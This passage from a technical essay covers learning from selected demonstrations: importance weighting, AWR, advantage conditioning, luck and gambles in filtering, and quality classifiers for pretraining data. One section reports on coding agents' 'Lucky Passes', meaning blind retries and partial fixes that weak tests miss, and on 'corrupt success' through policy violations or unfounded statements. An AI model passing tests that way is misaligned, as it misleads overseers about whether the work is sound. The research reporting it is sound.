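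They fix this with importance weighting, which gives each successful example an extra weight q(τ)/μ(τ), where q is a slightly out-of-date copy of the policy in training. As q approaches π, the bound approaches the true expected reward. In the lever example, the clone starts with odds of 2 to 1 for the right lever. If the developer recomputes the weights and refits the policy completely each time, the odds become 4 to 1, then 8 to 1, and the policy ends up always pulling right.

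The same feedback can also amplify a chance imbalance in the data. If both levers were equally good and the data happened to contain 51 right pulls for every 49 left ones, repeated refitting would keep increasing the share of right pulls. Qin and Springenberg point out that their method collapses onto one action, which "happens to be correct here", and they clip or smooth the weights to keep the policy near the data.

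They tested the method on a language model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen worked solutions that another AI model had written. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it scored 66.7 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for plain fine-tuning on the same examples, a difference of three problems. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 64.1 and 60.6 percent. The researchers didn't know how likely the other model had been to write each solution, so they used the starting model's probabilities in place of μ.

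Their robot experiment is closer to human imitation. They pretrained a policy on the "partial" kitchen demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on the top 5 percent of the "complete" ones.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on "partial" only | 37.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning with better examples sampled more often | 58.2 |
| The same, with importance weights | 61.8 |
| Cloning all of "complete" | 62.5 |

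Most of the gain came from sampling by quality. The further gain from importance weights was smaller than the variation between training runs.

Later work supports the general approach more than this particular version. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reran importance weighting as a baseline and found that it trained much like the paper's own method but performed worse in the end. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) objects that a bound does not establish a precise equivalence between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it proposes weighting each word by the probability the model already gives it. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) report that this scheme helps with some reasoning tasks but is unstable on others, and they stabilize it by tying the weights to the original model.

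### Putting the failures back

The lowest weight any of these methods can give a failure is zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues that this limit wastes information, especially on hard problems where successes are rare, and keeps the policy close to whatever produced the data.

Because a fixed negative weight on failures can wreck the model, the paper's method shrinks the weight on each failure toward zero as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Successes count in full, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Each failure counts in proportion to π(τ)/μ(τ), capped at 1, where π(τ) is its probability under the current model and μ(τ) is its probability when the data was collected. If a wrong answer's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02, it gets a tenth of its original weight.

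On two sets of mathematics problems, this method performed better than discarding the failures. After several rounds, and with some further selection of the data, a model with 8 billion parameters caught up with one of 70 billion. The failures in these experiments were a language model's own wrong answers, for which μ is known exactly. With human demonstrations, the developer has to estimate μ, usually by cloning all the data first. People's mistakes may also differ from the ones the system tends to make, and learning to avoid them would then help less.

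### When a few examples dominate

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared AWR with a method that uses the value estimates more directly. This method adjusts the policy's own action in the direction that raises the predicted return, and adds a cloning term to keep it near the data. It matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value function. The gap was largest on recordings of agents exploring almost aimlessly, where it scored 191 on one walking task and AWR scored 99. They advise practitioners not to use AWR.

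They give three likely reasons. One is that a few examples carry most of the weight, since an action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with e². If the advantages follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the data are about as informative as an evenly weighted sample exp(−σ²/β²) times the size. That is 37 percent of the data at β = σ and less than 2 percent at β = σ/2. In their experiments with a small dataset and a low temperature, AWR severely overfitted, meaning it memorized its examples and did poorly on new ones.

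A related weakness is that the weights are always positive, so training pushes up the probability of every recorded action, good or bad. This does no harm when the data contain several actions for the same situation, because the better ones have larger weights and take probability away from the worse. In a continuous world, though, hardly any situation occurs twice, so a large enough network can memorize the single action recorded in each one, regardless of its weight.

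Their remaining reason is that AWR's actions stay within the range of the recorded actions, while the rival method can move toward actions that score higher than any in the data. Some developers would count AWR's restriction as a merit. For those who chose imitation to stay near human behavior, the rival method's freedom is dangerous because value estimates are least reliable for untried actions. But an action within the recorded range can still be unlike anything a human did. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that outputs an average action will steer into the obstacle.

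### When the advantages are noisy

Grigsby and Qi studied what happens when good examples are rare by mixing recordings of agents at five skill levels on simulated control tasks. The hardest mix had nearly 65 poorer examples for each expert one. The estimated advantage was typically negative for more than half of the data, and sometimes for 90 percent, so only a small part of each training batch had much effect on the policy. Many estimates were also so close to zero that random error determined whether an action looked better or worse than average.

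The temperature, β, was also hard to set. It has the same units as the return, so a value that works when the return is measured in minutes is 60 times too low when it is measured in seconds. Grigsby and Qi tried nine reasonable combinations of temperature and rescaling on three simulated robots, and found that success on one robot was a poor guide to success on another. The combination that came first on one robot, with a score of 4,509, came last on another, where it scored 26 and the best scored 3,622.

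They switched to a yes-or-no filter that keeps every action with a positive advantage, and sampled high-advantage examples more often so that each batch contained enough of them. With these changes, their agents learned strong policies even from the 65-to-1 mixture. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) also drops the temperature and uses a quantile of the estimated values as its threshold. A quantile doesn't depend on the units of the return, so it should transfer more easily between tasks.

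### Robots that condition on advantage

Amin and colleagues used the advantage as a label to condition the policy on, instead of as a weight. They trained a value function on the robot demonstrations to predict how many steps remained until the task was done, with a large penalty for runs that failed. They then used the value function to compute each action's advantage. If the advantage was above a threshold for that task, the robot policy received the words "Advantage: positive" as part of its input. Otherwise, it received "Advantage: negative".

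Conditioning gives a result closely related to the AWR solution. AWR multiplies the demonstrators' probability for an action by exp(A/β), while conditioning multiplies it by the ratio from Bayes' rule. A developer can sharpen the result by raising that ratio to a power greater than 1, but Amin and colleagues mostly avoided this because high powers can drive the robot to extreme, aggressive movements at the edge of the data. They preferred to control the sharpness through the threshold.

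One experiment compared the three approaches on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the same robot data. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced much slower robots than conditioning did, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also fell far short. The comparison was not perfectly controlled. The AWR version started from a model whose pretraining had not included the labels, but AWR and PPO also had a slight advantage because they learned from data that the conditioned robots had helped to collect.

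In a separate test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or human corrections, it succeeded 97 percent of the time.

Selection was less useful for human demonstrations of a particular task. When Amin and colleagues fine-tuned on these demonstrations, they labeled every action positive, which amounts to plain cloning, and found that this worked slightly better than labeling actions selectively. They also labeled every human correction positive because they assumed that experts correct well. The labels therefore distinguished better actions from worse ones mostly in the broad pretraining data and the robot's own attempts.

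*ExToken* (2026), a later paper on fine-tuning robot policies, notes that developers can repeat the procedure as new experience comes in. In the first round, a positive advantage label means that an action was better than the human average. In later rounds, the data also include the robot's attempts, so the action is compared with the average across people and earlier versions of the robot.

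## Does a high score show that the behavior was good?

A mediocre demonstration can rank near the top even when the score measures exactly what the developer wants. If the developer wants fast drives and scores them by speed, a mediocre driver may still score well because every light was green, the roads were empty, or a risk that usually makes the trip slower happened to work.

### Luck

The simplest model adds luck to skill:

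score = skill + luck

If a demonstration's score is the sum of skill and luck, and the two are independent and follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the correlation between score and skill is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The top tenth of demonstrations by score then average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean in score but only 1.24 in skill. For the top hundredth, the figures are 2.67 and 1.88.

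Of the thousand drives, the fastest 100 averaged 23 minutes, 7 minutes faster than the overall average. If luck with lights and traffic accounts for half of the variance, it also accounts for half of that lead, so the same 100 drivers would average about 26.5 minutes on their next trip. This is called regression to the mean. The drivers are as skilled as before, but they were selected partly for their luck, which doesn't carry over to the next trip. It doesn't carry over to a clone either, so a developer who expects the system to average 23 minutes will get one that averages about 26.5. Only about 47 of the fastest 100 drives would be among the 100 most skillful.

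In this model, luck makes selection less effective, but a stricter filter still always raises the average skill of those selected. But Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that in other models the average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and later fall, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking. *A normative theory of luck* argues that in some conditions higher performance indicates lower merit, which makes the top performers poor choices to imitate.

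The obvious way to reduce the effect of luck is to average several attempts by each person. Suppose the 1,000 drives came from 250 people who each drove the route four times. Averaging each person's four journey times halves the spread due to luck and raises the correlation with skill to 0.89. A developer who keeps every drive by the 25 people with the best averages still has 100 drives, but the drivers' average skill is 1.57 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.24. The clone's average journey falls to about 25.6 minutes.

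A filter can select people instead of episodes. Grigsby and Qi did the equivalent with software agents. They recorded 50 episodes at each stage of an agent's training and graded all of them by the agent's average return. The rating threshold in the StarCraft II experiments also selected people, and ratings have the added advantage of accounting for opponents' strength. The wins-only filter in those experiments selected single games and produced a worse result, but that may be due to the smaller dataset.

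The arithmetic assumes that a person drives equally well every time. If people's driving varies a lot from day to day, selecting demonstrations by person keeps good drivers' bad drives and discards everyone else's best ones. The developer also needs to know who produced each demonstration and to have several from each person. One success is weak evidence of reliability, even for a strong AI agent. In *ClawTrack*, Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least one of three attempts on 76.4 percent of the text-only tasks, but all three on only 46.7 percent.

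### Easy starting situations

Suppose that half of the drives were at dawn and averaged 27 minutes, and half were at rush hour and averaged 33, with a standard deviation of 2.65 minutes in each group. The overall average is still 30 minutes, and the overall standard deviation is still about 4. But on average, fewer than one of the fastest 100 drives would come from rush hour. The filter would mostly select for time of day, so the clone would learn almost nothing about heavy traffic.

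The same thing happened in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, whose filter kept only runs in which the agent measurably improved the model it was training. The agent rarely did this on difficult mathematics tasks, so the filter kept few of those runs. The paper gives this as a reason the resulting agent was weak at competition mathematics.

A developer can rank demonstrations within each starting situation, for example by keeping the fastest 50 drives at dawn and the fastest 50 at rush hour. This works when there are a few known situations with plenty of drives in each. Real drives also differ in weather, roadworks and passengers, and grouping by enough of these differences leaves every drive in a group of its own. A value function avoids this problem by estimating the expected result in each situation, but it can only correct for circumstances that appear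 in its input. Correcting for the situation can also remove credit for good decisions. If the drivers chose when to leave, setting out at dawn was a good decision, but ranking within departure times ignores it.

### Gambles that paid off

Ordinary luck affects good and bad behavior alike, so selecting for it leaves the mix of behaviors roughly unchanged. A gamble is worse because the luck comes from taking a particular action, so selecting the lucky results also selects that action.

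Suppose 100 of the 1,000 drivers take a shortcut over a swing bridge that they can't see until it is too late to turn back. A quarter of them find it open to cars and arrive in 18 minutes. The rest have to wait and take 42 minutes, so the shortcut averages 36 minutes. The other 900 drivers take the main road, which averages 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. As before, half of the variance is due to luck. The clone copies the drivers' choice of route and their skill on the main road.

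| q | Shortcut's share of the kept drives | Average time of the kept drives | Average time of the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30.6 min | 30.6 min |
| 0.5 | 5% | 26.5 min | 28.9 min |
| 0.1 | 25% | 21.5 min | 28.7 min |
| 0.01 | 88% | 17.9 min | 34.5 min |

A mild filter helps because it removes the 75 failed gambles. A stricter filter that keeps only the ten fastest drives leaves almost nothing but shortcuts, and the clone trained on them is slower than one trained on all the drives.

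An action's share of the kept drives depends on how often it leads to a score that clears the threshold, regardless of how badly it turns out the rest of the time. A very high threshold therefore favors actions whose results vary widely, even when their average result is poor.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a similar case to test methods that condition on return. An agent has three actions, which appear equally often in the recordings. One always earns 1, and another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. Among the recordings that earned exactly 1, two thirds show the safe action and one third show the gamble. A clone trained on those recordings earns an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or −0.17, while always playing safe would earn 1. More data doesn't help, because the filter removes every losing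 gamble, so the clone only sees the gamble win.

### When learning from outcomes works

Paster and his co-authors proved that, with unlimited data and perfect training, conditioning on an outcome reliably produces it if and only if knowing that a run achieved the outcome gives no extra help in predicting how the environment responded to the agent's actions. The condition fails in the bridge example because if we know a shortcut drive took 18 minutes, we also know the bridge was open.

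Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave a version that allows for a little chance. It has three conditions:

- from every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the demonstrations achieve the return that the developer will ask for
- after any action, the environment does something other than its usual response with probability at most ε
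- the target stays consistent, so that the agent subtracts the reward it has already earned from what it still has to earn.

The average return then falls short of the target by at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where H is the number of steps. Starting situations may be random, since only what happens after an action has to be predictable. But the guarantee weakens quickly as H grows. For a task of 100 steps worth at most one point each, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 120 points. This is uninformative, because the task's maximum return is only 100.

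The researchers also found small cases in which conditioning fails badly. Suppose one action always returns 0.99, and another returns 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Conditioning on a return of 1 selects the second action every time. Conditioning on 0.99 fixes this case, but changing the target return doesn't help in other cases. Suppose a good action succeeds 99 percent of the time and a bad one 1 percent, but the demonstrators choose the good one only 1 percent of the time. Each action then supplies half of the successes. A clone trained on those successes chooses each action half the time and so succeeds half the time, compared with 2 percent for the demonstrators and 99 percent for always choosing the good action.

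Filtered cloning has nearly the same guarantee. The first condition is that enough demonstrations from every starting situation clear the threshold, but the rush-hour drives do not. Filtered cloning also learns from only a fraction q of the data, and q may have to be tiny for it to match the best policy.

Even when chance plays no part, the return of a whole run can hide good behavior. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving around a plane, with a reward in a central goal area and a penalty in the ring around it. Random walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so they earned negative returns. The return-conditioned methods never learned to earn a positive return. They did well when the reward instead rose gradually toward the goal, and also when they learned from 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations of manipulating a pen.

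### Scoring the average result of an action

If every instance of a gamble gets the gamble's average score, a lucky result no longer makes it look good. Advantage can provide this score if it comes from a network that predicts the average return after an action. The 25 fast shortcut drives and the 75 slow ones then all get the same poor score for taking the shortcut.

Paster and colleagues proposed a method called ESPER, which labels each run with the average return of a group of similar runs and trains a policy conditioned on that label. To form the groups, it trains a network so that knowing a run's group helps to predict the agent's actions but not the environment's responses. Winning and losing gambles get the same label because the agent did the same thing in both.

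The experiments compared ESPER with ordinary conditioning and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action. In the version of Connect Four used, the opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20 percent of the time, and one of the recorded players always plays there. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, the agent wins by making a 128 tile. The best possible average score is 1 in every game.

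| Game | Conditioning on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives ordinary conditioning a much lower score in Connect Four, 0.2, but ESPER scores higher than either figure. On 2048, ordinary conditioning did no better with all 5 million frames than with 5 percent of the recordings. ESPER's weaknesses are that it requires a reasonably good model of the environment, its training is sensitive to settings, and different training runs can group the same data differently.

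No averaging method can account for losses that aren't in the data. If a risky way of overtaking causes a crash once in every 1,000 attempts and the dataset contains 100 examples of it, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them shows a crash. If none does, the maneuver's estimated advantage will be positive, and drivers who do it habitually will look like the best drivers.

### Right results from bad steps

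Researchers who train AI agents face the same problem with runs that pass their tests. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,136 passing runs by coding agents with other successful solutions to the same tasks and classed 10.7 percent as "Lucky Passes". The rate ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 percent across models. In about a third of these passes, the agent kept trying similar edits until one worked. In another third, it made a partial fix that the tests were too weak to catch. The 10.7 percent depends on the researchers' cutoff, and *ClawTrack*, which uses different criteria, puts the share at 21.2 percent. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses "corrupt success" for the more serious case in which an agent completes a task by violating a policy or making unfounded statements.

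Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, tested whether such differences matter for imitation. They started with 155,144 coding runs that had all passed their tests and scored each on whether the agent narrowed its search, did what it said it would do, and changed its approach after errors. They then fine-tuned the same model on different sets of 1,024 runs and measured how many of the 500 problems in a standard benchmark it solved.

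| Training runs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.4% |
| Lowest-scoring | 21.8% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Highest-scoring | 27.6% |
| Chosen by a language model | 28.4% |

Training on the lowest-scoring runs made the model worse, although every run had succeeded. The gap between the highest-scoring and random sets is only 14 problems, and each set was used to train a model only once, so the gap may be partly chance. The gap of 29 problems between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sets is less likely to be chance. Choosing short runs did not help, so the benefit of choosing high-scoring runs isn't just due to their length.

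Judging the steps seems to work best alongside judging the result. The RSI-Dojo agent scored 53.29 when its training runs had to pass both filters, far above its scores with either filter alone. For research agents, *WebWatcher* (2025) first keeps runs with the right answer, then has a language model check every step to remove lucky guesses. Human graders may need to judge without knowing the result. In pilot studies for *Learning in a noisy world*, people found identical examples of communication more informative when told that the examples had led to success.

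Step-by-step scores can also be wrong. Sahoo and colleagues found that 15 of their 122 Lucky Passes were valid solutions that took an unusual approach. A developer who filtered on that score would discard these solutions along with the blind retries.

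## What does quality filtering do to language model pretraining?

Unlike a coding agent's work, which can pass or fail tests, most web pages have no result to measure. A developer who wants a language model to imitate only good writing therefore can't rank documents by return and needs another score.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, is behavioral cloning with writers as the demonstrators. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and each document is a demonstration. D is whatever people have put on the web. Developers get much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive includes many copies of privacy policies, as well as stray code, pornography and hate speech. Choosing which documents to pretrain on is therefore filtered behavioral cloning, usually with a small q.

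### How a quality classifier works

The usual score comes from a quality classifier. The developer

1. picks a trusted set of documents, such as Wikipedia articles
2. draws an equal number of ordinary web pages at random
3. turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its wording or meaning
4. trains a small model to tell from the embedding which of the two sets a document came from
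5. scores every web page by how likely the model thinks it is to come from the trusted set, and keeps the top share.

The developer's view of quality affects the filtering only through the choice of trusted set, because nobody judges pages individually. The trusted set is normally far too small to pretrain on directly.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3, an early large language model. The trusted set combined Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI kept a page with score s with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹ instead of using a fixed cutoff. A page with a score of 1 always stays, a page with 0.9 stays 42 percent of the time, and a page with 0 stays about once in 500 times. This is weighting more than filtering, and OpenAI chose it so that some text unlike the trusted set would remain.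 *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open dataset, used the same rule with its own classifier and a looser setting, which kept about 24 percent of the dataset's Common Crawl text. GPT-3's setting would have kept about 6 percent.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared recipes by training models in the same way on different selections from Common Crawl. Their chosen recipe, DCLM, uses a classifier based only on words and pairs of neighboring words, which they trained on about 400,000 documents. Half of its trusted set came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and half from popular answers on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The set contains no encyclopedia or books.

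The scores below are for models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each score is an average over 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Trusted set | Share kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 |
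| A mix like GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Pages popular on Reddit | 10% | 34.7 |

Changing the trusted set mattered more than changing the threshold. In a separate comparison with smaller models, asking a language model whether each document was helpful worked less well than the word-pair classifier (28.6 against 30.2), and ranking pages by how many others link to them did worse than no quality filter. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality helped little in picking training data. Adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources improved models trained on weakly filtered text but slightly hurt the model trained on DCLM's selection.

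The full pipeline reduced 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6 percent. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on the remaining tokens scored 64 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent but took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

OpenHermes is synthetic (*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2026), so DCLM judges human writing partly by its likeness to AI-written text. Another common method has a large language model grade a sample of pages, then trains a small classifier to predict the grades. The FineWeb-Edu dataset uses grades from 0 to 5 for educational value. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) reports that it matched the performance of training on 350 billion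 tokens of raw English text with a tenth of the tokens. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) extends grades to ungraded documents differently, by grouping similar documents, grading a few from each group, and splitting any group whose grades are mixed. Models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters, each trained on 172 billion tokens, did better with filtered text than with a random selection.

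### Text unlike the web

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study first released in 2025, showed that a quality classifier does not select the web pages most similar to the trusted set, although developers often assume it does.

Let T(x) be how common a document x is in the trusted set, and W(x) how common it is on the ordinary web. A perfect classifier that has seen equal numbers of both gives it the score

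s(x) = T(x) / ( T(x) + W(x) ) = r / (r + 1), where r = T(x) / W(x)

The score rises whenever r rises, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by r. A document can earn a high r by being common in the trusted set or by being rare on the web. Suppose all text came in four kinds:

| Kind of text | Share of trusted set | Share of web | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanations | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.97 |
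| Encyclopedia entries | 20% | 2% | 10 | 0.91 |
| News reports | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Everything else | 10% | 77% | 0.13 | 0.11 |

News is the largest category in the trusted set, but it ranks below explanations and encyclopedia entries because it is already common on the web. If the developer keeps the top 3 percent of the web, the training data contains no news. The kept text also has twice as many encyclopedia entries as explanations, which doesn't match the trusted set, because a cutoff keeps the web's proportions among the kinds of text that pass. A developer who wants the trusted set's mix can use importance sampling, which draws web pages with probability proportional to r. This works because W(x) · r equals T(x).

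Nait Saada and colleagues tested this on models with 350 million parameters. They filtered a web collection of 32 trillion tokens using several trusted sets and many thresholds, always keeping enough text to train without repeating any. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy generally rose as they kept less of the collection. The exception was a trusted set of mathematical pages, where the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because the selected text was too specialized.

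They also measured each model's loss on the trusted set, or how badly it predicted that text. Stricter filtering kept lowering this loss only when the trusted set was ARC-Easy itself. With every other trusted set, the loss fell at first and then rose as the filter got stricter. With two of these sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. If filtering worked by making the training data resemble the trusted set, the loss should have kept falling in every case.

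To find out why, the researchers divided one trusted set into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions of the top tenth and sharply worsened predictions of the bottom tenth. The classifier was in effect filtering the trusted set too, moving the model away from the parts that look like ordinary web text. Those parts seem to have been less useful for the test, since fine-tuning a larger model on the top tenth improved its ARC-Easy score, while fine-tuning on the whole set did not.

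Importance sampling had the opposite effect. With a trusted set of instructions and answers, it improved predictions of the trusted text but lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy.

In another experiment, the researchers used a classifier to pick the top 20 percent of the web and treated this large selection as a new trusted set. A model trained directly on that set scored 50.1 percent on ARC-Easy. They then used the set to build a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1 percent of the web as ranked by that classifier scored 53.8 percent. They conclude that filtering can beat having unlimited trusted text. The comparison is not quite fair, because the second model learned from a far narrower selection, and narrower selections usually scored higher in this study.

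The paper advises developers to use small trusted sets to remove bad text at scale, rather than to look for a tiny subset of the best text. That advice fits poorly with the accuracy curves, which mostly kept rising as the filter tightened. It makes more sense as an explanation of why the filter works: much of the benefit that people credit to choosing text similar to the trusted set comes from choosing text unlike most of the web.

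"Quality" also depends on the test, since no trusted set was best on every benchmark. The researchers proposed a stricter standard, under which text counts as cleaner only if a model trained on it predicts the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text does. Documents scrambled to different degrees mostly met this standard, with less scrambled text counting as cleaner, but the levels that a quality classifier assigned did not.

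### When no filter is best

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which selection of data gives the best model when compute is unlimited. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of this pool.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two uses of words like "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
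| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM | The best of those by quality classifier, without duplicates | 2.1% |

They then trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text many times. They measured each model's loss on three other collections. Two of these consist of educational or AI-written text, so the test did not favor messy writing.

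Training on the unfiltered pool gave the worst results with little computation and the best with enough. Models of 330 million parameters and above eventually did better on it than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do as well on the pool as on data from the four milder filters. DCLM's filter left only about 14 million tokens, which could have made the comparison unfair, so Mohri and colleagues also tried 100 million tokens of DCLM text and found that the pool still gave better results.

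Even deliberate junk did surprisingly little harm. The researchers added web pages with the words of each page in random order. Adding these scrambled pages, up to several times the size of the pool, eventually improved the loss of the 330-million-parameter model. A scrambled page about Paris still has "Paris" near "France", so the model can learn something from it. The damage appeared only in the opening words of a document, where there is too little text to detect scrambling. The model learned nothing useful from random strings of letters, but larger models were less affected by them, probably because a large enough network can handle junk separately from good text, without the two competing for space as they do in a small network.

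False information is more dangerous than noise. Suppose a fraction p of the relevant pages give the right answer to a question, and a filter keeps a fraction a of the right pages and b of the wrong ones. The share of right answers after filtering is

p · a / ( p · a + (1 − p) · b )

Filtering raises the share of relevant pages that are correct only if it keeps correct pages at a higher rate than incorrect ones. If 90% are already correct, a filter that keeps correct pages at twice the rate of incorrect ones raises the share only to about 95%. A severe filter may also remove every relevant page. In a small check on four academic subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. That ratio could be very different for subjects that attract more misinformation.

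To estimate when training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on a filtered version, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with pools of up to 10 billion tokens. With a model of 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered pool overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass at 670 million tokens, three at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extending the trend to 240 trillion tokens puts the crossing point near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs at the time. They cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The date at which filtering will stop helping is very uncertain, because the extrapolation is to a pool 24,000 times larger than the largest they tested and compares raw text only with RefinedWeb, not with DCLM's stricter selection.

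The Apple result and this one are compatible because they concern developers with different compute budgets. A developer with enough compute to train on one trillion tokens can use less than half a percent of a 240-trillion-token pool, so a filter only determines which part. With a budget of 1,000 trillion tokens, the developer could go through the whole pool about four times, or through DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens about 260 times. After 260 passes, the model has little left to learn from the filtered text, and even poor pages add something.

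The Apple models trained on 8 billion tokens from a pool of 32 trillion, so they were clearly in the first position. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a link between the amount of computation and the best fraction of data to select, and found no clear trend. But they made sure no model repeated text, so their runs could not show how running out of text affects a model. The studies also used different measures, accuracy on tests in one and loss in the other. Before either study, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that filtering too aggressively can make a model worse.

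The claim that using no filter is best applies to how well a model predicts text, not to how it behaves. A model trained on everything can continue a careful explanation very well, but it can also continue an insult. It needs a prompt or further training to determine which kind of writer it imitates.

### Whose writing passes

Because the trusted set defines quality, a filter can exclude some people's writing as well as junk. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Newspapers from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to get higher scores. A newspaper's average score had a correlation of 0.30 with the share of local adults with a degree and −0.30 with the share of the county's population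 living in rural areas.

Each factor has a small effect once the others are held constant. The average score is one percentage point higher where local home values are twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees is 17 points higher. All the school and neighborhood factors together account for about 14 percent of the variation between schools. But the differences add up between a rich city suburb and a poor rural county, and a strict threshold can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in who passes the filter.

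Topic and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling the article's length raised the score by 9.

The classifier's scores had little to do with other measures of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. On essays from an English test for foreign learners, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question predicted the scores far better than the marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction. The formula for r may explain why truth makes so little difference. A classifier can detect only differences between the trusted set and the web, and a false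 story in newspaper style looks much like a true one. The researchers had no access to GPT-3's training data, so they could not determine how these scoring patterns affected the model.

Newer classifiers have the same weakness in other forms. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that a DCLM-style classifier may mark news articles as low quality because they aren't questions and answers. Nait Saada and colleagues found that one of their classifiers had learned to treat short documents as good because its trusted set contained short documents.

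Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. All three educational classifiers they tested scored the rewrites higher on average. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 percent of the pages went from rejected to accepted at the usual threshold. Some of the error comes from the language model whose grades the classifiers are trained on. On 100 documents chosen because rewriting had changed their scores a lot, human graders using the same criteria gave marks that were on average 0.77 points lower than that model's.

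Turki and colleagues used a classifier trained only on Nordic languages to select French text. A language model trained on that text beat one trained on text selected by a French classifier. Good writing may have features that are common across languages, or the trusted sets may merely share a layout. They say they can't tell which.

### Selecting for safer behavior

A developer can also choose pretraining text to keep a model from learning harmful behavior. In the experiments described earlier, Korbak and colleagues trained every model for the same 3.3 billion tokens, so filtering meant repeating the remaining documents several times. This repetition may partly explain why filtering reduced general ability. But on a test of writing working programs, with 100 attempts at each problem, filtering was the only method that matched plain training.

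AWR barely improved on plain training and lost a good deal of general ability. It performed much like reward-weighted regression, so subtracting a value estimate brought little benefit here. This may be because a sentence's offensiveness depends less on luck or circumstances than a robot's success does, so there is less for the value estimate to correct.

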